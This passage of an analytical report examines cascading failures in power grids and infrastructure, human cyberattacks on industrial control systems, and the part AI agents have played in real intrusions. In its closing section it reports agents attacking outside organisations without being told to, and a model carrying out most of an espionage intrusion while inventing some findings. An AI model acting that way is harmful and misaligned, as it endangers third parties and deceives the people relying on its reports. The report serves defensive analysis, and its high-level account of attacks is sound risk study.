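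The failure of the small generators was more worrying. Their protection was supposed to disconnect them if they lost their link to the main grid, but the lightning's effects triggered it in many generators that had not lost that link. Hundreds of unrelated owners had installed protection with similar settings, so the generators disconnected together. Ofgem also found that the operator's methods of estimating such losses were not robust enough. Utility Week reported that another possible fault recorded at the time could have disconnected up to 1,600 megawatts, including small generators, which was again more than the reserve, so the grid had been running with less protection than its operators believed.

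Relays disconnected about 5% of demand, the frequency recovered, and everyone had power again within 45 minutes. The railways took much longer to recover. Power Technology reported that software flaws on some trains caused long delays. Many of these trains had shut down automatically when the frequency fell, and some needed a technician to restart them.

### Texas, February 2021

The Texas grid never collapsed, but this was arguably the worst of the five events for customers. Officials later attributed 246 deaths to the storm, many from cold. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered 20,000 megawatts of power cuts, the largest manually controlled load shedding in US history. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days, according to the official count quoted in American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

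The federal energy regulator, FERC, and the reliability organisation, NERC, jointly investigated the blackouts in *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). The cold affected more than 1,000 generating units in Texas and nearby states, 57% of them gas-fired, as Utility Dive reported. Some units froze, and many others could not get enough gas because wells and processing plants had frozen too. Spare power stations offered little protection because the same weather disabled them as well.

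The gas and electricity shortages then made each other worse. Gas wells and compressors need electricity, and NBC DFW reported that the power cuts contributed to well closures, which further reduced the fuel available to power stations. Many gas companies had never told their electric utilities that their sites were critical, so the utilities cut them off like any other customer.

Buldyrev and colleagues modelled this kind of mutual dependence, but here it didn't lead to total collapse. Operators broke the loop by cutting demand, and some gas kept flowing throughout. Early on 15 February, though, the grid's frequency fell so low that after about five more minutes at that level, generators would have begun disconnecting to protect themselves. Texas has only weak links to its neighbours, and a complete shutdown would have required a black start in freezing weather with little gas.

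The February 2021 freeze was the fourth time in a decade that cold had threatened the reliability of an American grid. Federal investigators had called for better winter preparation after the first. FERC's *Final report February 2021 freeze underscores winterization recommendations* quotes the head of NERC on the need for "substantially better coordination" between the gas and electricity systems.

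### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to find out why. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as the first of its kind because it spread through rising voltage, whereas most earlier cascades had spread through overloaded lines or falling frequency.

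Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network in every cycle without doing useful work. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage. When too little equipment is absorbing it, the voltage rises until generators disconnect to avoid damage. In Spain, many of the generators that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them pushed the voltage higher and caused more generators to disconnect.

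Power had begun to swing back and forth across the grid half an hour before the blackout. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which was a sound response but also raised the voltage. The voltage rose faster from 12:32. At 12:32:57 a transformer in southern Spain disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts were lost 19 seconds later, and a further 928 within the next two seconds. The grid lost a total of more than 2,500 megawatts in about 78 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The Spanish and Portuguese grids then lost synchronization with the rest of Europe, and their last link to France failed at 12:33:24.

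This happened only because many weaknesses coincided. Under Spanish rules at the time, solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Several large conventional power stations absorbed less than they should have, and the rules set no financial penalty for that. Operators had to connect shunt reactors by hand, and had disconnected some of them only minutes before, when the voltage was low. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) reports that about 58% of reactor capacity was in use at 12:32.

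The voltage margins were also very narrow. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Some disconnected below those limits because their owners had set the protection wrongly. Rooftop solar systems, which the grid operators could not monitor or control, also disconnected. The panel concluded that no single factor would have caused the blackout on its own.

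Load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed for a different problem. It responds to falling frequency by disconnecting customers, which tends to raise the voltage. The panel's simulations also showed that more inertia would not have kept the two countries' grids synchronized with the rest of Europe, which weakens the case Titz and colleagues make for adding inertia.

The disturbance stopped at the French border, apart from a brief interruption in a small area on the French side. The links that had disconnected then provided the fastest way to restore power. By 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, the first line from France was live again, and the link to Morocco followed at 13:04, according to PAC World. Black-start attempts failed in six parts of Spain, which had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. Portugal asked two power stations for a black start within ten minutes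 of the collapse, but its first working island formed only at 16:11. Failed telephone links at power stations and local network companies slowed the work further.

Restoring power in Spain and Portugal took most of a day, even with help from neighbouring countries. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00, but some customers waited longer. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, reported that it had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00, more than 18 hours after the collapse. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British research centre UKERC, says the last supplies returned after about 17 hours, and Power Magazine reports that restoration took up to 16 hours in some regions.

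The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage* reported that Damian Cortinas, the chair of ENTSO-E's board, said nothing in the findings indicated a cyberattack. Speculation about one had begun almost immediately after the blackout. The panel found root causes much like those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe, whose investigators had already recommended better voltage support.

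### Failures that spread through shared software

A blackout spreads along power lines, so geography and protective equipment can contain it, but a software fault can appear at thousands of organisations at once, even if they have nothing in common except a supplier.

On 27 June 2017, destructive software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Western governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence. NotPetya reached its first victims through updates to accounting software that many businesses in Ukraine used, then copied itself across their networks and made their computers unusable. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

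Banks, government offices and the postal service in Ukraine lost the use of their computers, and staff at Chernobyl had to measure radiation by hand. The shipping company Maersk could not run 17 of its 76 port terminals normally, although its ships kept sailing. But Ukraine's transmission operator, Ukrenergo, reported that the attack on its office computers did not affect the power supply.

Maersk's servers were redundant but not independent. About 150 of them controlled access to the company's network, each with a copy of the same data, so the network could survive the loss of any one. The NotPetya malware wiped them all except one in Ghana, which was offline because of a local power cut, the journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired*. Maersk then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Without that power cut, recovery would presumably have taken longer.

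On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. No attacker was involved. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. The effects were still large because many of these machines belonged to large organisations. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and emergency call centres in several US states lost some of their systems.

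CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had crashed could not start up and download the correction. Technicians often had to repair them one at a time. The company reported that 97% of affected systems were back online by 25 July, six days after the outage began. Most airlines recovered within a few days, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up. Backup computers did not help if they ran the same security software, and recovery time depended on how many people were available to make repairs.

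A cluster of outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 revived the fear of a coordinated attack. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported for the Associated Press that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. The stated causes were ordinary:

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
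|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other office services worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Air travel, with a nationwide ground stop of more than four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Some payments and transfers | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | Music, app and support services | An internal update |
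| 17 November | National Security Agency | An internal network for classified information | Maintenance, which the director of national intelligence linked to urgent security updates |

United Airlines and Marriott also had failures that week. The ground stop was the longest in 25 years. It shows that a fault in a communications network can halt an essential service nationwide without damaging equipment. An intruder breached an unclassified CIA system in a separate cyberattack, which became public later that month, but investigators did not connect the breach with the outages.

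AI played an indirect part in these events. Microsoft said that AI agents had not caused its outage. But AI tools had recently found serious flaws in PHP, software that runs much of the web, and organisations were rushing to install fixes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems had failed to restart properly after those updates, including at the NSA. When thousands of organisations install the same fix within days, a mistake in it can cause a common-cause failure. Delaying updates is also risky. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers now use AI to study security updates and exploit the flaws those updates fix.

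Electricity, gas and water supplies largely kept running through NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage. This was probably partly because both mainly disabled Windows computers, and the relays, governors and PLCs that control equipment directly generally don't run Windows. Control networks are also separated from office networks and updated more slowly, which probably helped. A turbine can keep turning while the office computers are down. The services that failed mostly consisted of handling information, such as booking passengers, moving payments and dispatching ambulances. An airline, for example, cannot safely operate flights if it doesn't know where its crews are.

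That is only partly reassuring, because NotPetya spread indiscriminately and its makers do not seem to have designed it to operate breakers or pumps. Some control rooms also run Windows, and a faulty update there could leave operators unable to see the state of their system, as FirstEnergy's operators were in 2003.

### From accidents to attacks

These cases show that engineered redundancy does not always confine the harm. A grid that meets the N-1 criterion can black out within an hour or so of the first failure, and some of its own protection systems can help spread the failure. In each blackout, several defences were weak at the same time, and operators did not know how weak.

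The same investigations also leave out nearly all the disturbances that engineers contained, because there was little to investigate. Most cascades in the outage records ended at their first stage. Even when the defences fail, damage often stays local. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how a broken wire took a 400-kilovolt line out of service. Minutes later, an unexpected loss of generation overloaded other lines, and part of the country was cut off from the rest of the grid with far too little power. Load shedding could not save that area, which collapsed immediately, but the rest of the European grid kept running. Power cuts in Britain have also become fewer and about 60% shorter since 1990, according to the government's *Measures to make Britain's power network more resilient planned*.

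Accidents show what is physically possible, but not what an attacker could cause deliberately. Nobody planned the combination of voltage limits, reactor settings and power swings that blacked out Spain and Portugal. The panel needed ten months and data from across the industry to reconstruct it. An attacker would have had to recognise it in advance and act during the few minutes when it mattered. Attackers have cut power in Ukraine, but on a much smaller scale than any of these five blackouts. In 2003, the software fault and the overgrown trees coincided by chance, but an attacker with enough access could deliberately disable alarms and then disconnect equipment.

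The restoration times need similar caution. Protective relays shut power stations down to prevent damage, so in 2003 and 2025 the operators had mostly sound equipment for rebuilding the grid, and nobody was interfering with the repairs. Recovery within hours or days is a fair expectation under those conditions, but it would be much less certain if an attacker had damaged large transformers or still had access to the control systems during the restart.

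## What human attackers have achieved against industrial control systems

No publicly known cyberattack has caused a cascading failure in a power grid. Attackers have cut electricity and heating, wrecked centrifuges and shut down a petrochemical plant, but the damage stayed local. People planned and carried out every attack in this table, so these attacks are a baseline for judging what AI agents would add.

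| Attack | Target | Preparation | Physical effect | People affected | Duration | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, about 2007–2010 | Uranium enrichment plant in Iran | Years | About 1,000 centrifuges damaged | No public service | On and off for months or longer | Its makers built it for one plant |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Three electricity distributors | Probably six months or more | At least 30 substations disconnected | About 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | Crews restored power by hand |
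| Ukraine, December 2016 | Transmission substation near Kyiv | 2 to 11 months | About 200 megawatts disconnected | Part of Kyiv | Just over 1 hour | Attackers' errors and quick restoration |
| Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Safety system of a petrochemical plant | About a year or more | Two emergency shutdowns | No public service | Not officially disclosed | Safety controllers shut the process down |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | Electricity company | Up to 3 months in the control system | Power cut during missile strikes | Not published | Not published | Unknown |
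| Lviv, January 2024 | City heating company | Perhaps nine months | Heating failed | More than 600 apartment buildings | Almost 2 days | Engineers repaired the controls |
| Poland, December 2025 | At least 30 wind and solar farms | At least three weeks at some sites | Contact with grid operators lost | None | Not published | Farms could generate without the link |
| Poland, December 2025 | Large heat and power plant | Perhaps nine months | None reported | None | None | Security software |
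| Poland, December 2025 | Smaller heat and power plant | 11 days | Turbine and water treatment stopped | None | Brief | Staff reloaded backups |

### Damage inside a single plant

Stuxnet was a malicious program that most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, but Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing. The program also infected about 100,000 computers elsewhere, but it checked for the equipment used at Natanz and did not interfere with other machinery. Its makers limited the physical harm by designing it this way, and the victims' defences contributed little.

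In Saudi Arabia, intruders reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant. Part of the plant stopped in June 2017, and engineers attributed it to a mechanical fault. It stopped again in August, and this time investigators found malicious code in the safety controllers. The code contained a mistake, so the controllers detected an inconsistency and shut the process down, as designed. The security company FireEye later found that the intruders had spent almost a year in the plant's networks before reaching the safety system. The US government has since blamed a Russian state research institute.

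Nobody was hurt, and the intruders' further plans remain unknown. If their code had worked, the plant could have kept running without its last safeguard, making an explosion or a release of toxic gas possible. The intruders' error triggered the fail-safe, which worked as designed, but a competent version of the same attack might not have triggered it.

### Power cuts and lost heating in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, intruders disconnected substations at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within 30 minutes of one another, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. This was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause power outages, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the security training institute SANS. The intruders may have spent six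 months or more studying the companies' systems.

They also tried to slow the recovery by disabling equipment and, at one company, flooding the call centre with calls. Staff switched to manual operation and restored power within hours. Restoring the control systems took far longer. Two months later, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reported that all three companies were still working under constraints. A country with fewer field crews, or with substations that staff can't operate by hand, might have waited longer for power.

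E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and reached only a small share of the country's consumers. One physical reason the outage did not spread is that the attack hit local distribution networks, where disconnecting customers reduces the load on the high-voltage grid above. Grid operators do much the same on purpose when they shed load.

A year later, intruders cut off a transmission substation near Kyiv, disconnecting about 200 megawatts, a fifth of the city's consumption, according to OT Security Notes (2026), the LMU teaching series. The intruders had been in the company's office network since October 2016 at the latest, and possibly since January. Slowik (2018), in *Anatomy of an attack*, called the direct effects "rather unimpressive". The attackers used software to operate the breakers, a task that several people had done remotely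 at the same time in the 2015 attack. The 2016 outage was smaller and shorter than the one in 2015.

The attackers probably intended far more damage than they caused. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* describes a later reassessment by Slowik, published by the industrial security company Dragos. He concluded that they wanted a wider outage and lasting damage to equipment, which could have stretched the disruption to months. But they reached fewer control systems than they intended, and their attempt to disable protective relays failed because of errors in their own code. Even without those errors, other safeguards in the substation might have prevented the damage. The short outage in Kyiv is therefore weak evidence about how well a grid withstands competent sabotage.

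Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave its hackers a much stronger motive. In April of that year, Ukrainian defenders and the security company ESET stopped an attack on high-voltage substations that, according to Ukrainian officials, could have cut power to about two million people. In October, intruders caused a power cut, but a wave of missiles hit the grid the same day, so it is hard to tell how much of the disruption the intruders caused. The security company Mandiant reported the intrusion a year later, without naming the victim or saying how many customers lost power or for how long.

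In January 2024, an attack on a heating company in Lviv left residents of more than 600 apartment buildings without heating in freezing weather. The controllers received false measurements, and cold water circulated through the radiators. Repairs took almost two days, several times longer than the restoration in 2015. A heating network withstands the first minutes of a failure better than a power grid does, but engineers must reheat it before customers notice any improvement, and homes become dangerous sooner without heating than without power.

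### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, described these attacks a month later, and in August 2026 it disclosed another target, a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) calls the campaign the first against the country's energy sector with a purely destructive aim.

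At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged equipment that connects each site to its distribution operator. The operators could no longer communicate with the farms or control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* says the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too, but concludes that losing all 30 farms at once would not have affected the stability of the Polish power system at that time.

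This is plausible. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, or 5% of the national total, and wind and solar farms seldom all run at full output. Poland is also part of the continental European grid, which holds reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts. Great Britain's smaller grid held about a third as much on the day of its 2019 power cuts. The conclusion about Poland therefore depends on the size of the grid and the reserves available on the day, and may not hold for an island or a larger set of farms.

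In *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, Dragos, a company that took part in the response, is more concerned about the number of sites the attackers reached. Small farms often share the same equipment and settings, so an attack that works at one can work at many, which is the common-cause problem Stockton described for small solar and battery installations. Many of the farms are also too small to fall under the security rules that bind large power stations. A Dragos analyst told Cyber Daily that countries that get at least half their energy from renewables should pay particular attention, because they may have too few thermal power stations to fall back on.

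The attackers seem to have at least partly automated the damage at the farms' substations, and the automation was crude. CERT Polska found that when it failed on one device in a section of a network, it did not go on to the next, which is the only reason some equipment survived.

At the large heat and power plant, security software largely contained the attack. It detected that files were changing and stopped the destructive program on more than 100 computers where it had already started. The attackers tried a slightly altered version the same day, which also failed, but they overwrote parts of some server disks by another method. The software stopped the program only after staff or their tools had missed several chances to remove the intruders. Suspicious activity at the plant went back to March 2025, though CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group was behind all of it. Because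 the attack was stopped when it was, it did not show whether the plant could keep supplying heat without its computers.

AI played a small part. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written most of the destructive script used against the manufacturing company. The script's method of overwriting files was apparently chosen for speed but was slower than overwriting everything.

### The plant that blamed a contractor

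At the smaller plant, the attackers did disturb a physical process. At about 7 a.m., they stopped the controllers for a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system, and locked staff out of them. The plant could no longer generate heat and electricity together. The attackers also disabled ten network devices to delay repairs.

Staff started the recovery at about 7:30. They reset the controllers and reloaded saved copies of the control programs, and no customer lost heat or power. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers remained in the network until about 10:10, so staff worked for more than two and a half hours while the attackers were still inside. It is encouraging that a small plant with good backups managed this, though the attackers apparently did not try to undo the repairs.

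The plant assumed that a contractor doing maintenance at the time had made a mistake, and reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day, and took more than three months to establish what had happened. Resetting the controllers had shortened the outage but erased their logs, and the attackers had destroyed other evidence. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that investigators could reconstruct the intrusion only because one device ran older software that kept its logs through a reset.

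The intruders had reached the plant from a wind farm through a private communications service that both sites used. No electrical disturbance passed between the sites. The service was their only connection, so a power-flow model would show no link between them.

Politicians described the danger differently. In the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (January 2026), Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the attacks had no negative consequences and never threatened critical infrastructure, by which he meant the transmission networks. A senior minister said they had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* (July 2026) attributed the attack to a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB, and also said that 500,000 people could have lost electricity.

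Half a million is roughly the number of customers who get heat from the large plant, so these statements may have described a threat to heating as a threat to electricity. They don't strictly contradict CERT Polska, since a local power cut can affect many people without destabilising a national grid. But CERT Polska published its reasoning about the farms, while neither government has published an analysis to support the larger claim. Tusk's assurance also looks less complete since August, because a turbine did stop.

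### Access held in reserve

Some intruders gain access but cause no visible disruption. In February 2024, US agencies and their allies warned that Volt Typhoon, a group they link to the Chinese state, had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations and kept its access to some of them for at least five years. At a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, the intruders stayed for more than 300 days and took information about the layout and operation of its grid, but disrupted nothing.

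The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt essential services during a crisis or war, because the information it collected had little value for ordinary spying. China denies involvement. The intrusions were mostly in office networks, and the agencies warned that the group could move from there into operational technology. Volt Typhoon is good evidence that capable attackers can get into utilities and stay there, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they could cause a cascade. The group hasn't tried to cause one, so its intrusions haven't tested the utilities' redundancy.

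### What the public record leaves out

In February 2021, a worker at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical used to reduce acidity, jump to more than 100 times its normal level, and immediately changed it back. The county sheriff announced that an intruder had tried to poison the water. Officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other checks would probably have caught the problem.

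Two years later, the former city manager said that an employee had probably caused the change by mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. Oldsmar still appears in many lists of attacks on water systems, usually as an example of a near-disaster.

Mistakes in the other direction are probably more common. An attack enters the public record only if somebody notices a problem, recognises an intruder as the cause and publishes the finding. Staff at the smaller Polish plant and at the Saudi plant noticed a shutdown but attributed it to an ordinary cause. CISA mentions three more Ukrainian organisations that intruders entered in 2015 without affecting operations, and most accounts of the attack leave them out. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and governments classify what they know. CERT Polska has called for unexplained failures to be reported, but EU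 law requires more limited reporting, according to The Record.

Investigators also have good reason to doubt reports of cyberattacks. The SANS team was privately sceptical when Ukraine first blamed hackers for the 2015 outage, because industrial companies often have reliability problems and wrongly blame malicious software that happens to be on their networks. If investigators suspected attacks more readily, they would catch more real ones but also raise more false alarms like the one at Oldsmar.

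Because of these gaps, nobody can calculate what share of attacks succeed. Most of the failures and an unknown number of small successes are missing from the record. The gaps matter much less for blackouts that affect millions of people, because these get an official inquiry, as in 2003 and 2025, and a cyberattack would be hard to overlook. It is therefore fairly safe to say that no cyberattack has yet caused a large cascade, but the record is too incomplete to show that few attackers have tried to cause one.

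### Strong defences or limited attacks

The harm may have stayed small because built-in redundancy and manual recovery worked. Ukrainian crews restored power by hand, the Saudi controllers shut down safely, and Polish staff had backups ready. Service returned within two days in every case where the duration is known, even though the attackers often tried to delay repairs.

The other explanation is that the attackers held back, made mistakes or never attempted a cascade. Stuxnet's makers confined it to one plant. Coding errors spoiled the attacks in Kyiv in 2016 and in Saudi Arabia. In Poland, the attackers cut the farms' communications but left them generating, and nobody outside the group knows whether they chose to stop there or didn't know how to do more. Volt Typhoon has so far not used its access to disrupt anything.

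Both explanations are partly right, but they apply to different stages of an attack. The evidence for recovery is good, at least when the disruption is local and the main equipment survives. The evidence that redundancy stops a deliberate disturbance from spreading is much weaker, because no known attack has caused one large enough to test this. The 2015 attack disconnected customers rather than power stations or major lines. The 2016 attack disconnected a single substation, and N-1 and the reserves behind it are meant to absorb losses of about that size.

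The number of cases is also tiny. Cyberattacks are publicly known to have cut electricity to customers three times, all in Ukraine. Suppose that each had the same probability p of starting a large cascade, independently of the others. The probability that none of them did so is

P(no cascade in three attacks) = (1 − p)³

If each outage has probability p of starting a cascade, the chance of seeing no cascade in three outages is (1 − p)³, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 63%. Three outages without a cascade are therefore consistent with a negligible risk or with one above 50%. The thousands of line outages that Dobson and colleagues studied give engineers better grounds for confidence, but those outages were accidents rather than attacks.

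The war in Ukraine is better evidence than the count is of how hard it is to cause a cascade with a cyberattack. Russia has had skilled hackers, years of experience with Ukrainian utilities and a strong motive to black out the country. If a cyberattack could easily cause a cascade, it would probably have happened by now. Ukraine's grid can suffer one, as it did on 23 November 2022, when missile strikes disconnected all of the country's nuclear power stations and blacked out much of neighbouring Moldova. This evidence is limited, however, because Russia had missiles and so had less need of a cyberattack that might fail, and because Ukrainian operators have had more practice at recovery than almost anyone else.

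If human attackers have mostly lacked time, skilled people or detailed knowledge of each site, software that supplies those things could change the outcome even if defences stay the same. Breakers that crews can operate by hand and backups that staff can reload would also help against an AI agent, but defenders cannot count on an attacker making coding errors or a government choosing to wait.

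## What AI agents have done in real networks

AI agents have helped attackers break into government bodies and infrastructure operators, but nobody has publicly shown that an agent has disturbed a physical process such as water supply or power generation. The cases differ mainly in how much of the work people did. Some attackers used AI only to write tools, while others chose a target and left most of the intrusion to AI. In a few cases, agents attacked outside organisations without being told to attack anyone.

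| Case | What AI did | Scale | Physical effect | Duration | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial controllers, August 2026 | Wrote scripts | Sites in at least six sectors | None confirmed | Not published | Attackers were apparently still preparing |
| US water utilities, from July 2026 | Unknown | Dozens of utilities in at least 12 states | Water pressure changed in some towns | Not published | Unclear |
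| UK power plant, reported August 2026 | Unknown | One plant | Plant shut down | 4 days | Wider grid unaffected |
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Most of the intrusion | About 30 targets, a few breached | None reported | Not published | AI errors, and Anthropic's detection |
| Monterrey, January 2026 | Most of the intrusion | One water utility, in a wider campaign against Mexican public bodies | None | Not published | Failed login attempts |
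| Taiwan, July 2026 | Most of the intrusion | 85 government accounts breached, at least seven energy companies scanned | None reported | About 4 days | Not published |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Attacked without instructions to do so | About 700 agents | None | Several days | Hugging Face's defences |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Attacked without instructions to do so | 10 of 122 test runs | None | 4 days | Human reviewers and users |

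### Scripts for industrial controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts for breaking into Siemens S7 programmable logic controllers (PLCs). *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) lists manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings as the main targets. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying sites and refining their tools to cause disruption later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, also describes the activity as mostly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

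The agencies did not name a group, say how many sites were affected or explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. They mentioned "cascading impacts across interconnected systems" as a possible consequence, but were referring to supply chains and dependent facilities rather than a blackout spreading through a grid.

AI mainly saves attackers time and training here. The weaknesses and much of the software the attackers built on were already public, but turning either into a working tool used to take someone who understood industrial equipment. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, told The Record that the reported activity was the first half of a disruptive operation and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done."

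Past attacks by humans give some reason to doubt that. The intruders in Kyiv in 2016 and at the Saudi plant in 2017 reached the control systems, but errors in their own code spoiled the rest of the attack. An attacker who can change a controller's settings must also know which change would do lasting damage at that particular plant. AI may well help with that too, but the agencies published no evidence that it had.

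### Water utilities and a British power plant

Attackers disturbed physical processes in the summer of 2026, though AI's role is unknown. In April, US authorities had disclosed that a group linked to Iran was targeting internet-connected PLCs at energy, water and government sites. A separate wave of attacks on water utilities began on 27 July, according to the security company LevelBlue. By early August, dozens of utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). Officials suspected Iranian involvement.

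The disruption was limited. Sabin (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that the hackers affected water pressure in some towns, where officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution.

As of 17 August, there was no evidence that the attackers had used AI, according to *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS. Most of the victims were small community systems with poorly protected controllers, so the attackers may not have needed AI. Two days later, the five agencies issued their warning about AI-written scripts, and Sabin linked it to the water attacks by saying that the controller named in the warning had played a key role in them. But LevelBlue reports that the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency had found compromised controllers from a different manufacturer at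 the water utilities. The same attackers may still be behind both campaigns, since the group linked to Iran targets several makes of controller, but the scripts are not evidence that AI was used against the water systems.

The failures also did not cascade, because water systems in different states don't share pipes and a failure in one could not overload the next. The attackers exploited similar weaknesses in similar equipment at many utilities at once, another example of the common-cause problem, this time across state lines. Each utility's customers depended on their own system's storage and staff, and a working system in the next state could not help them.

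Less is known about the British case. On 22 August, The Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a UK power plant at about the time the US water attacks began. It said the plant had shut down for four days, but that the attack had not affected the country's wider power supply. A security specialist at Nozomi Networks told Sabin, with medium confidence, that the same group was behind the American and British attacks. LevelBlue considers it unresolved who the attackers were, what method they used and how far they got into the plant's operational technology. The type of plant is not public, and no published evidence shows whether the attackers used AI.

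It is also unclear whether the intruders or the staff stopped the plant. In 2021, the operators of the Colonial Pipeline in the United States shut it down after criminals attacked the company's office computers, because they feared the attack might spread to the pipeline's control equipment. If something similar happened in Britain, the four days may reflect the time the operators needed to trust their systems again more than physical damage. Either way, the N-1 criterion covers the loss of one plant, so it is unsurprising that there was no wider effect.

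### Intrusions that AI mostly carried out

*Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, describes an espionage campaign that the company's own model, Claude, largely carried out. The report attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a small number of them.

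Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude overstated some of its findings and invented others, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and then closed the accounts. It was able to do this because the attackers used its commercial service, which it could monitor. It could not have monitored a model running on the attackers' own computers.

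The campaign included no attempt to operate industrial equipment. An intrusion at the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, in northern Mexico, came closer to that. An unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026, and reached the utility's office network in January. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos to help with those from the utility.

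Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, most of them AI-written malicious scripts. Claude planned the intrusion and built and revised the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. The techniques were familiar, but the work went much faster than usual. One of the attacker's control systems went from basic to polished in two days.

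The attacker asked Claude for a general survey of the utility's office network and showed no particular interest in industrial equipment. Within hours of gaining access to the network, Claude identified a server that connected the office computers to the utility's operational technology and rated it a valuable target. It tried to log in and failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further.

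This matters because many intruders get into a utility's office network for ordinary reasons, such as stealing data, and most of them would not recognise an industrial system. Their ignorance has given utilities modest protection, which AI weakens. We can learn much less from the case about what would have happened after a successful login. Disrupting a water supply takes knowledge of the particular plant, beyond the general knowledge of industrial products needed to recognise a gateway, and the attempt ended before Claude needed that plant-specific knowledge.

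Dragos said it had not seen AI autonomously compromise and disrupt infrastructure, and concluded that current models gave attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. This judgement is more credible because Dragos sells industrial security and has little commercial reason to play down the danger. Later cases have not clearly overturned Dragos's judgement, though the British one might if investigators publish more.

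### How seven energy companies came to be "breached"

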